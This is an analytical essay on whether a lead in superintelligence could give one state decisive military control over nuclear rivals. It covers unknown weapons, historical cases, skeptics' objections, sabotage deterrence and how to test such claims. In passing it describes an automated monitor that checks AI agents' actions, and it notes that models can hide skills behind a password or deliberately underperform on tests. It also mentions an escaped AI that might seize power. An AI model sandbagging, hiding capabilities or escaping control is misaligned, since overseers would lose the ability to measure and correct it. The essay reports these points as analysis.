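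Anthropic already runs far more agents than took part in the incident. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. They aren't equivalent to a large company's workforce of the same size, because the figure counts running copies, some of which may be doing very small jobs. The figure also isn't evidence that the agents share a purpose of their own. They work on what Anthropic's staff ask them to do, and their skill at writing code doesn't show that they could govern a country.

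Anthropic's figures show how few people it takes to supervise so many agents. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In a sample of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. The monitoring system also marks about 100,000 records of agents' work for further review each week, and Raj reports that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. A human workforce of that size would include thousands of people who could notice a suspicious order and object to it. In Anthropic's system, software does most of that checking, and the company plans to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices.

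## Do weapons nobody can yet describe count as an argument?

Many people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage add that it would invent weapons beyond anyone's present knowledge. Most objections to the other six routes, by contrast, concern particular weapons or methods. A government that fears better submarine detection can build quieter submarines, but it cannot prepare for something nobody has thought of. Still, people who make this argument need a good reason to expect a decisive advantage from weapons they cannot describe.

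### Predicting the winner without the moves

Great scientists have been badly wrong about the near future of their own subject. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and 12 years later the United States had the bomb. So experts today may see no way to disable a nuclear arsenal from a distance, but that does not prove there is none.

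Someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he cannot guess Garry Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict a friend's turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty" in an article of that name.

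In an early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop every technology people can foresee, along with many "of which we are as yet clueless". He thought the foreseeable ones would probably include weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the 20th century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft, happening in less than a decade. He also expects "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine", and suggests it might become possible to deactivate all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely, but doesn't say how. Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of possible superweapons with "unknown unknowns".

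Security scholars discuss the same idea under the name "wonder weapons". Weisiger accepts that, almost by definition, nobody can say exactly what one would look like, so he looks for limits that would apply to any weapon, such as countermeasures and how fast factories can replace losses. The Modern War Institute's article says a wonder weapon is possible but suggests that American officials should avoid sweeping claims about AI "Wunderwaffen". Nazi propaganda used that German word for weapons such as the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, yet Germany surrendered eight months after it began firing them.

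### What the chess analogy leaves out

The prediction about Kasparov rests on a long record of games under fixed rules. Rating formulas turn such records into probabilities. For example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Chess programs also improved gradually. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018.

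War has no comparable record, and nobody has used a superintelligence to fight a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

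Science has a long record of discoveries, but people have not always found what they wanted. Every ordinary game of chess can end in checkmate, but physics may not allow anyone to deactivate a warhead from the other side of the world. Yudkowsky's passenger can count on reaching the airport because a road leads there, and even the best driver could not reach an airport on an island without a bridge.

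Chess players also start with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, after removing its queen. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Trading off the bishops and knights would raise the lead to 50%. Though a much weaker player, titotal won by trading whenever possible. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong copy of the post, objects that such programs choose moves as if their opponents will play perfectly, so they pass up most chances to attack. Even without its queen, a program trained to exploit human mistakes does extremely well against strong players.

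The reply shows that skill can overcome a larger handicap than titotal's games suggest. But nobody knows how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome in war. Chess also has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, which a rival about to lose a war could use to destroy the winner's homeland.

### The Aztecs and the atomic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm its rivals as completely as Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison supports the argument in one respect, because even the best Aztec strategists, who had never seen horses, steel swords or cannon, could not have listed the weapons they were about to face.

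But those weapons did not win the war on their own. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then swept through the city and killed the new emperor. Cortés returned in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies, and the city still held out for about three months.

The conquest did lead to lasting control, since Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years. However, Spanish and Aztec technologies had developed separately for thousands of years, whereas American and Chinese AI researchers read the same papers and are months apart. Spain won no comparable victory over France or the Ottoman Empire, which also had the weapons that helped it in Mexico.

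The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a closer precedent, because both superpowers knew the same physics. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that the United States did not gain control of the world when it got the bomb. Wu argues that rivals can often thwart a bid for domination because they only have to counter it, which usually takes less time than achieving domination.

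The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no nuclear weapons. The American government never tried to conquer the world, so this case doesn't prove that a more ruthless government would have failed. But it shows that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon, use it twice, and still not get its way with its main rival.

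According to the Modern War Institute's article, when the American nuclear monopoly ended, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on filter papers, yet some senior officials still refused to believe the test had happened. The first deployment of a superintelligence would probably leave no equally clear sign, according to the article, so a leader might plan around a monopoly that had already ended.

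### How often technology jumps

Wars are few and hard to compare, but researchers can measure how often technology makes sudden leaps. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It counted a jump as large if the jump equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if it clearly broke from the trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. This is a loose upper limit, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps.

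Memory may exaggerate how common such leaps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists technologies that were plausibly big discontinuities. According to a comment on it, AI Impacts had investigated seven of these and confirmed only three.

Trends in the AI Impacts data averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years each. Suppose AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, and 50 independent measures of military technology follow the same pattern. About five of them would jump in that decade. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one jump would be about 40%. Proponents are therefore right to expect surprises if AI speeds up research that much.

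Grace (2020), writing for AI Impacts, describes the ten events that caused large, robust jumps, and three of them were new weapons. But a large jump in one measure is still far from a decisive strategic advantage.

| Weapon | Size of the jump | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Its shells rose about 25 miles, against about 1 mile for the previous known record | It was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, and Germany lost the war that year |
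| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, against about 2 for the best earlier explosives | The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | The Soviet Union had it first, and the United States tested its own the next year |

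Grace adds that an observer could plausibly have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because they used a newly discovered source of energy, and by the time scientists understood that they were possible, they were already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI might make such discoveries more often, but new forms of energy have historically been rare.

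These rates cannot settle the matter. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts treats capabilities that start from nothing separately, and an entirely new kind of weapon might be one. Bostrom warns against predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other breakthroughs. His warning is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it should also put less weight on the examples of Cortés and Rutherford.

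### From a discovery to a working weapon

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a more intelligent system would learn more from each experiment and design faster, more informative ones. This would reduce the number of experiments but not remove the need for them. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* explains that a new electronic device often works the first time because engineers assemble it from parts whose behaviour they already know. Engineers have no such stock of well-studied parts for building machines on the scale of molecules.

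The same post considers the counterargument that an AI could simulate everything, since physicists already know the relevant laws. But exact calculations on ordinary computers quickly become unmanageable as the number of interacting particles grows, and only experiments can show whether an approximation is good enough. Predicting an enemy's response is harder still. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who notes how quickly uncertainty grows when forecasting further ahead.

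The leader would then need materials and factories. According to a comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement of the atomic bomb, and people wrongly credit its sudden arrival entirely to physics. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went into building plants and producing those materials.

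About 79 months passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test. If AI had made every step ten times as fast, the work would have taken about eight months. If it had sped up only half the work by that much, the total would have been more than three and a half years. A leader six to twelve months ahead might keep a monopoly in the first case but would probably lose it in the second.

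A finished weapon also has to work against an enemy, and soldiers have to learn how to use it. Weisiger expects that a military AI would have blind spots, especially when first deployed, and that opponents would look for them. An actor trying to disarm a nuclear power would have only one attempt, so it could not fix the blind spots and try again.

The rival's AI would also be inventing things, even if more slowly. Aschenbrenner himself expects new weapons and new defences to upset the balance of deterrence "rapidly and repeatedly". Repeated upsets would be very dangerous, but they count against lasting control, because whoever was ahead after one could lose that lead in the next.

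### Destruction without control

Some of the most plausible new weapons would only destroy. Aschenbrenner fears new biological weapons and others that kill on a huge scale, and AI might make such weapons available to many more people. But killing people does not make the survivors obey, and a disease could spread back to the attacker's population. A nuclear power under such an attack could still retaliate and would have little left to lose. Threatening to use the weapon might win concessions, but a rival with nuclear weapons or a similar weapon could threaten the attacker in return. The main exception is an AI that wanted people out of its way and had robots to keep it running, since it would not need anyone's obedience.

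### How much probability an unnamed weapon can bear

The chess analogy and the historical cases can support only a very uncertain probability estimate. The table uses illustrative figures to show how two reasonable people might estimate it. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Doubtful estimate | Confident estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI produces a weapon that rivals did not foresee | 80% | 95% |
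| The weapon can prevent serious nuclear retaliation | 10% | 50% |
| The leader deploys it before rivals adapt | 30% | 60% |
| The leader trusts it enough to act | 50% | 80% |
| The leader gains lasting control | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 0.6% | 18% |

The two people nearly agree that there will be surprises, which is the part the argument supports best. Their final estimates still differ thirtyfold, mostly because of steps on which chess provides no evidence. The estimates should be higher if the AI lead is much longer, and lower if it lasts only a few months and rivals can copy it. To avoid double-counting, someone who has already allowed for better submarine detection and missile defence should include only other weapons here.

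A probability of a few percent is enough to justify precautions. Governments often prepare for unlikely disasters, and they can keep several kinds of nuclear forces or watch rivals' military research without knowing which weapon to fear. The same probability is a reason to be careful about building superintelligence at all, because an AI that escaped control might be the one to invent the weapon.

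A plan to win needs a weapon its planners can describe, because they have to decide how much to spend on it and judge when it is ready and whether it has worked. If an undescribed weapon has a 5% chance of existing, a plan that relies on it will fail 95% of the time, but rivals may react to the attempt whether or not the weapon exists. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect fear of AI superweapons to tempt governments in the same way. Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how soon it will matter.

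## Why do skeptical specialists remain unconvinced?

Most specialists who doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage still think AI is important. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless superintelligence is decisive immediately, he sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on it, since the country could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Other skeptics, who study deterrence, past wars or the spread of technology, doubt different steps in the argument.

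### Objections from four fields

Scholars of nuclear deterrence, such as Acton, Panda, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, doubt that an actor with a lead in AI could make retaliation harmless. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which armies build into many kinds of equipment, and argues that AI's effect on deterrence depends on how they use it. Even a single property of AI can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. If AI lets a state punish an attack very quickly, its threats become more believable, but its opponent may also fear that, even if it backed down, nobody could stop the punishment in time.

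Lonergan therefore expects no uniform effect on deterrence. Proponents can answer that electricity also led to radar and to the plants that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. A general-purpose technology can produce specific weapons, and one that defeated the second strike would be enough, but proponents then have to identify that weapon.

Students of military history have a different doubt, that armed forces can own a technology without knowing how to fight with it. In May 1940 France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. But the German army had grouped its tanks into armoured divisions and equipped them with radios, and it defeated France in six weeks. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, makes a similar point about the present in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He says AI accounts for only about 1% of the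 American defence budget, and he sees the contest with China as a test of which armed forces can adopt AI successfully.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 also supports the proponents' case, because Germany won quickly without better equipment. If AI could work out better ways to organise and fight, its owner might win just as quickly. But France had no nuclear weapons to fall back on when its army lost.

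Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how long new technologies take to spread. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper claiming that a government with a new AI model could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI, in an issue titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies had taken far longer. In *Engines of Power* (2021), he and Allan Dafoe studied electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He told ChinaTalk that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy, and that its cotton industry mattered less.

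Ding's recent example comes from OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in. An army would have to make such adjustments across hundreds of thousands of people.

Ding allows that AI could be different if it accelerates its own development and spread, though one of his readers complained that he gives this possibility only one sentence. Another reply is that a decisive advantage might not require AI to spread through the economy. The Manhattan Project, for example, did not depend on American companies first adopting nuclear physics. Ding's history is therefore most relevant to routes that depend on adoption across a whole economy or army, such as growth and AI workforces, and least relevant to those that a small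 team could carry out, such as cyber operations.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the comparison with electricity to AI as a whole and reject treating it like "a separate species". In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build with it, the early adoption of those products, and the longer adaptation of people and organisations. AI could speed up invention enormously without speeding up adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they attribute to the use of tools rather than raw intelligence. If that is right, a rival with slightly worse AI but plenty of factories and warheads would still be powerful.

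*Existential and/or Normal Technology* reports a reply based on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the American and Chinese governments realise what is at stake and create special economic zones without many of the usual obstacles. This is plausible, since governments often suspend rules in wartime, but suspending rules doesn't remove physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to set. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, but objects to calling something "normal" when it might change human life more than any earlier invention. Vaccines changed human life greatly without making anyone dominant, and the same could be true of AI.

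### Do the skeptics assume slow progress?

Proponents often say that skeptics assume AI will improve slowly and rivals will keep pace. This is partly true of Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objections are largely about time. Ding jokes that AGI has been two years away ever since he started working in the field in 2017. But that forecast can still come true, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast as a year earlier is a reason not to rely on the old pace.

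Other skeptics allow for fast progress. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for much of the paper that AGI may arrive soon, then ask whether it would give anyone a decisive advantage. They imagine numbering successive levels of AI capability. Advocates of a race seem to expect that, at some level, AI would defeat any rival just one level behind. But perhaps level 30 would defeat level 15 and not level 29, so the leader would need a very large lead.

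Faster progress would help the leader open such a gap, but the rival could close it by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

Their answer to the possibility of an intelligence explosion is less convincing. They argue that an explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI, so no state would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but the AI itself might then hold the advantage. Reed (2026) gives a more direct answer in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI could fully automate AI research without becoming superintelligent in every field.

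Objections based on retaliation depend least on the assumption that AI progress will be slow, because faster research would not let a president rehearse a disarming strike. But even Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out changing their minds if progress is very rapid.

Many of the proponents' scenarios assume that the leader gains decades of progress while the rival keeps the forces it has today. A real rival would probably have AI only months behind the leader's and strong reasons to use it for defence.

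### The seven routes compared

The table compares each route with the five conditions for a decisive strategic advantage. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each route, and they apply to a state facing a nuclear-armed rival.

| Route | Lasting lead | Specified capability | Deployment before rivals adapt | Confidence to act | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Needs years without much copying | Clear | Slow and visible, but gives rivals no obvious moment to fight | High, since growth risks little | Weak while the rival can retaliate |
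| AI that improves AI | Its main contribution, though leads are now only months | Missing, since it must feed another route | Fast for software, slow for hardware | Depends on the other route | Depends on the other route |
| Disarming strike | Needs about two to five years | The most detailed | Doubtful, because many countermeasures are cheap | Low, because one missed submarine could be ruinous | Mostly unexplained |
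| Cyber operations | Perhaps months | Clear for single networks, not for whole countries | Fastest | Low, because effects on real systems are uncertain | Weak, because victims can repair and retaliate |
| Persuasion and strategy | Must outlast the rival's learning | Clear for changing opinions, not for surrender | Possible without new factories | High for small moves, low for bold ones | Weak, because most effects fade |
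| AI workforces | Must last until robots are ready | Clear at home, vague abroad | Slow, because it needs robots | Depends on whether the AI obeys | Strong, but only after another route has won |
| Undescribed weapons | Unknown | Missing | Unknown | Low without testing | Unknown |

Every route has at least one serious gap, but the gaps differ, so proponents can try to combine routes. Self-improving AI might provide the lead, a disarming strike might secure victory, and robots might carry out the occupation. But the combined plan would be ready only when its slowest part was. AI hackers might be ready in weeks while interceptors and robots took years, and the actor would have to keep its lead the whole time.

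The entries would differ for an AI system acting on its own behalf. It might not need good odds of success or anyone's obedience, but it would start with far fewer resources.

### From superiority to control

Mateusz argues that advocates of a race usually explain how their side would get ahead but say little about what it would do next. One partial exception Mateusz mentions is Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits. Under this proposal, countries would keep joining until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer too. But that could take many years, and Mateusz expects the coalition to have only a short time before China caught up.

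The United States has repeatedly been far stronger than its opponents without gaining lasting control over them. At the peak of the Vietnam War, it had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and it dropped more bombs on Indochina than it had in all of the Second World War. North Vietnam took Saigon two years after American combat troops left. In Afghanistan, American forces and their local allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban returned in 2021. In Iraq, American troops reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but they then faced years of insurgency, and Iran gained much of the influence over the new government that the United States had wanted.

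More powerful weapons would not have solved the main problems. American commanders often could not tell fighters from civilians, the governments they supported did not win enough loyalty, and voters at home grew tired of the wars. AI surveillance and robots might make an occupation easier, but they would not make people accept a government imposed by foreigners.

Proponents can also reply that the leader would only have to stop a defeated rival from rebuilding its nuclear weapons or advanced AI, not govern it. Iraq offers some support for this, because after its defeat in 1991 it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes under sanctions and inspections. But foreign governments could not be sure that it had, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Secret AI work could be even harder to rule out, because anyone can hide a copy of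 a trained model on a few disks.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons to resist these terms with. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Yet within 15 years North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, had tested a nuclear bomb. Mateusz points out that the United States attacked neither the Soviet Union in the 1950s nor North Korea in the early 2000s, despite its superiority. He infers that it would not attack China to protect a lead in AI. If so, China might dismiss American threats as a bluff.

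### What rivals would do beforehand

A rival that expected to lose its independence could sabotage the leader's AI programme, attack it openly or seek an agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying on the leading state's AI programme. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would be a last resort, along with threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leading state could protect itself. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and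 rivals could sabotage the construction.

If the leader were six months ahead, sabotage that delayed it by six months would be enough to prevent a decisive advantage. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on one large building, so it would continue elsewhere. Stronger security might also make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. Lonergan adds that a state can hardly deter the development of something it cannot describe, because it does not know which signs of progress should trigger a response. She thinks threats against power supplies, data centres and access to chips could still influence the leader's decisions.

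Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war only if its rivals were unaware of how much superintelligence mattered, failed to notice the project, or believed that they could win the race. But advocates of racing assume that governments understand the stakes, and a project that large would be hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leader cannot count on victory. Katzke and Futerman fear that a rival might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

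The leader's nuclear weapons would discourage a preventive attack by a rival, just as the rival's weapons discourage a disarming strike. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is. The likelihood depends partly on what the rival believes, because a government that shared the skeptics' doubts would have much less reason to bomb a data centre.

Katzke and Futerman think states could agree not to race, even though each may seem better off racing whatever the other does. In their view, a race is so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to do so. The problem would then be trust, which inspections could help to build. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*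 (2025) is less optimistic about traditional arms control and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when two states would both choose to pause. A simplified version of their model shows why doubts about a decisive advantage make a pause easier to sustain. Suppose two evenly matched states are pausing, and either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90% by racing alone. Racing also carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the paper's figure. If the loser gets nothing, each state should keep to the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, that threshold falls to about 0.9.

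A leader could also keep its advantage and promise not to abuse it, which Patell and Guest call "restraint." They explain why such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that would deter the United States today, such as damage to its reputation, might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power. Its government could also change, or power could change its intentions. Public promises would be less convincing than measures that made it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow.

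They think restraint is much more practical if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. A government that mainly wanted to avoid being dominated could accept strong limits on its own power, but one that wanted to dominate others could not, because effective limits would remove the advantage it was racing for.

### What the probabilities add up to

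Someone can think each condition for a decisive advantage is likely to be met and still think the advantage itself is unlikely. Suppose a route has a 70% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, provided it has met the previous ones. Its chance of meeting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each chance is 90%, the chance of meeting all five is about 59%.

Multiplying can mislead if the estimates ignore how the conditions affect one another. An AI powerful enough to meet one condition might easily meet the others too. If all five depend entirely on whether superintelligence is as powerful as proponents expect, and each has a 70% chance, the overall chance is also 70%, rather than the 17% that multiplying gives. But meeting some conditions also makes others less likely, so the overall chance could be below 17%.

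Proponents need only one route to succeed. There are six, if AI that improves AI is counted as a way of strengthening the others rather than as a separate route. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. However, all six need a lasting lead, so they are not independent. Suppose the chance of a lasting lead is 10% and, if the lead exists, each route has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 10%, because they all fail without the lead.

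If the lead has a 50% chance and each route then has a 10% chance of working, the total chance is about 23%. New evidence about how long leads last should therefore change the estimate for every route. The chances are also correlated because most of the routes have to overcome the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Why there is so little good analysis

Much of the important evidence is secret. Navies do not publish how quiet their submarines are, and governments do not reveal how orders would reach their nuclear forces during an attack. People with access to this information can rarely write about it, so those who do write about it have to guess. Either side could be wrong because of technology that only a few officials know about, such as a sensor that undermines the skeptics' case or a countermeasure that undermines the proponents' case.

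Publishing a detailed argument can also be dangerous. A convincing explanation of how to disable a country's nuclear command would help anyone who wanted to try it, and would alarm that country. Responsible authors leave out the details a skeptic would want to check, so readers cannot tell whether the authors have a strong argument.

Few people know enough about both AI and nuclear strategy. AI researchers may not realise how many ways governments can protect their missiles, and nuclear strategists may judge AI by models that are already out of date. In Perry World House's collection, experts from several fields disagreed on whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study by Coates, who concludes that technical obstacles make a decisive advantage unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI.

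Ding suspects that money also discourages criticism. He says many of the people best qualified to challenge Anthropic's views on China now work for the company or hope to, though he gives no figures. Employment there could affect the debate even if nobody changed their mind, because employees may be reluctant to criticise the company in public.

AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Newer models had already overtaken the three in Payne's nuclear crisis games, and AISI's cyber tests became too easy within months. Submarines, silos and command networks change much more slowly, so a careful study of how nuclear forces survive an attack can remain useful for years after its estimates of AI's abilities are out of date.

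## What evidence would make a route persuasive?

A proponent could start with the rival's nuclear forces and work backwards to what the leader's AI would have to achieve. Most published arguments instead start with how capable AI will become and leave the weapon, the schedule and the rival's response for later.

### What a complete case would contain

The claim that "AI will make nuclear deterrence obsolete" is too vague to check. Here is a checkable version, with invented figures: if American AI is at least 18 months ahead of Chinese AI in 2032, then by 2036 the United States could follow every Chinese missile submarine for 30 days, destroy almost all of China's nuclear forces at once and stop the missiles that survived. It could do this even if China spent $50 billion a year on countermeasures from the day it noticed the effort. American leaders would accept the remaining risk, and China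 would surrender its remaining warheads and admit inspectors. Specialists could test most of this claim piece by piece.

Barnett and Scher give another reason to name the capability. A project that knew which capability it wanted might be able to get it with less intelligent AI, and so run less risk of losing control than one that built superintelligence first and then looked for a use for it.

| Part of the case | Suitable method | What the method cannot show |
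|---|---|---|
| The holder and the rival | Historical comparison | How an actor without precedent, such as an AI system, would behave |
| The size of the lead | Tests of both sides' AI, and forecasts with resolution dates | What the rival is hiding |
| The capability | Engineering cost models and trials of prototypes | Whether it would work against an enemy trying to defeat it |
| The build schedule | Engineering models and records of similar projects | How far AI will shorten steps that nobody has yet automated |
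| The rival's best countermeasures | Adversarial review by deterrence specialists | That no better countermeasure exists |
| The leader's confidence before acting | Force-exchange models, which calculate what survives an attack | Mistakes in the assumptions that go into them |
| The political result | War games and historical comparison | What real leaders would do with millions of lives at stake |

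Even the size of the lead is hard to establish. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer can train a model to hide a skill until someone enters a password, that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, and that nobody knows how to find the upper limit of what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. They also propose tracking "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use the country's chips for a national purpose and the chips being ready. A country with more chips could take longer to mobilize them in a crisis if they belonged to dozens of companies that were using them to serve customers.

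The schedule has to include the rival's response. If the leader needs four years to build a capability, and the rival notices after one and needs two more to counter it, the capability is obsolete a year before it is ready. Engineers can estimate the leader's building time, but estimating the rival's response takes people who know the rival's forces and are trying to make the plan fail. These reviewers should have the leader's plan, a realistic budget and AI as good as the rival's would be. If they can restore a secure deterrent for less than the leader would spend to defeat it, the case is much weaker. If they find nothing after a year, that is some support for the case, but they may have missed a response that would work.

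Force-exchange models are most useful for finding out which assumption matters. Suppose the rival has five submarines at sea. If the leader has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it has a 95% chance of finding them all. At 90% each, that drops to 59%. The leader can't get the right figure from the model, so it would have to test its system by hunting its own submarines. Even if it found the submarine in 20 trials out of 20, the result would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a failure rate of nearly 14%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the leader would need about 300 successful trials in a row. Even then, it would have tested the system only on its own submarines and crews, whose habits it knows.

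War games can reveal reactions that planners missed, such as a rival sending its submarines to sea years earlier than expected. But the players know that nobody will die, and a dozen games cannot establish a probability. Forecasts with resolution dates make people commit to a prediction. Both sides would have to accept the answer to a question such as "Will a contractor deliver a working space-based interceptor for less than $1 million by the end of 2032?" But a good record on such questions wouldn't show why a forecaster was right or whether they could predict a nuclear crisis.

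### Could AI make military hardware ten times cheaper?

Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. This claim is worth checking because his case for a disarming strike depends on it and he gives figures.

His first piece of evidence is that aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile on an index of industries' exposure to AI. The index measures how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much money AI would save. Real estate ranks about as high, yet an AI that did all of an estate agent's work would barely change the price of a house.

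The accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, are more informative. Pimpale gives each kind of spending as a range across the two. One end of each range matches Rocket Lab's 2024 accounts, as republished by the company-filings website edgar.tools, so the other end must be Firefly's. "Cost of revenues" means what a company spends to make and launch what it sells.

| | Rocket Lab | Firefly |
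|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28% | 48% |
| Sales and administration | 21% | 22% |
| Cost of revenues | 51% | 31% |
| Reduction in total cost if the first two became free | 2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Fall in cost of revenues also needed for a tenfold reduction | 80% | 68% |

(Firefly's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) So even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Rocket Lab's 2025 accounts imply a similar reduction, 2.1-fold.

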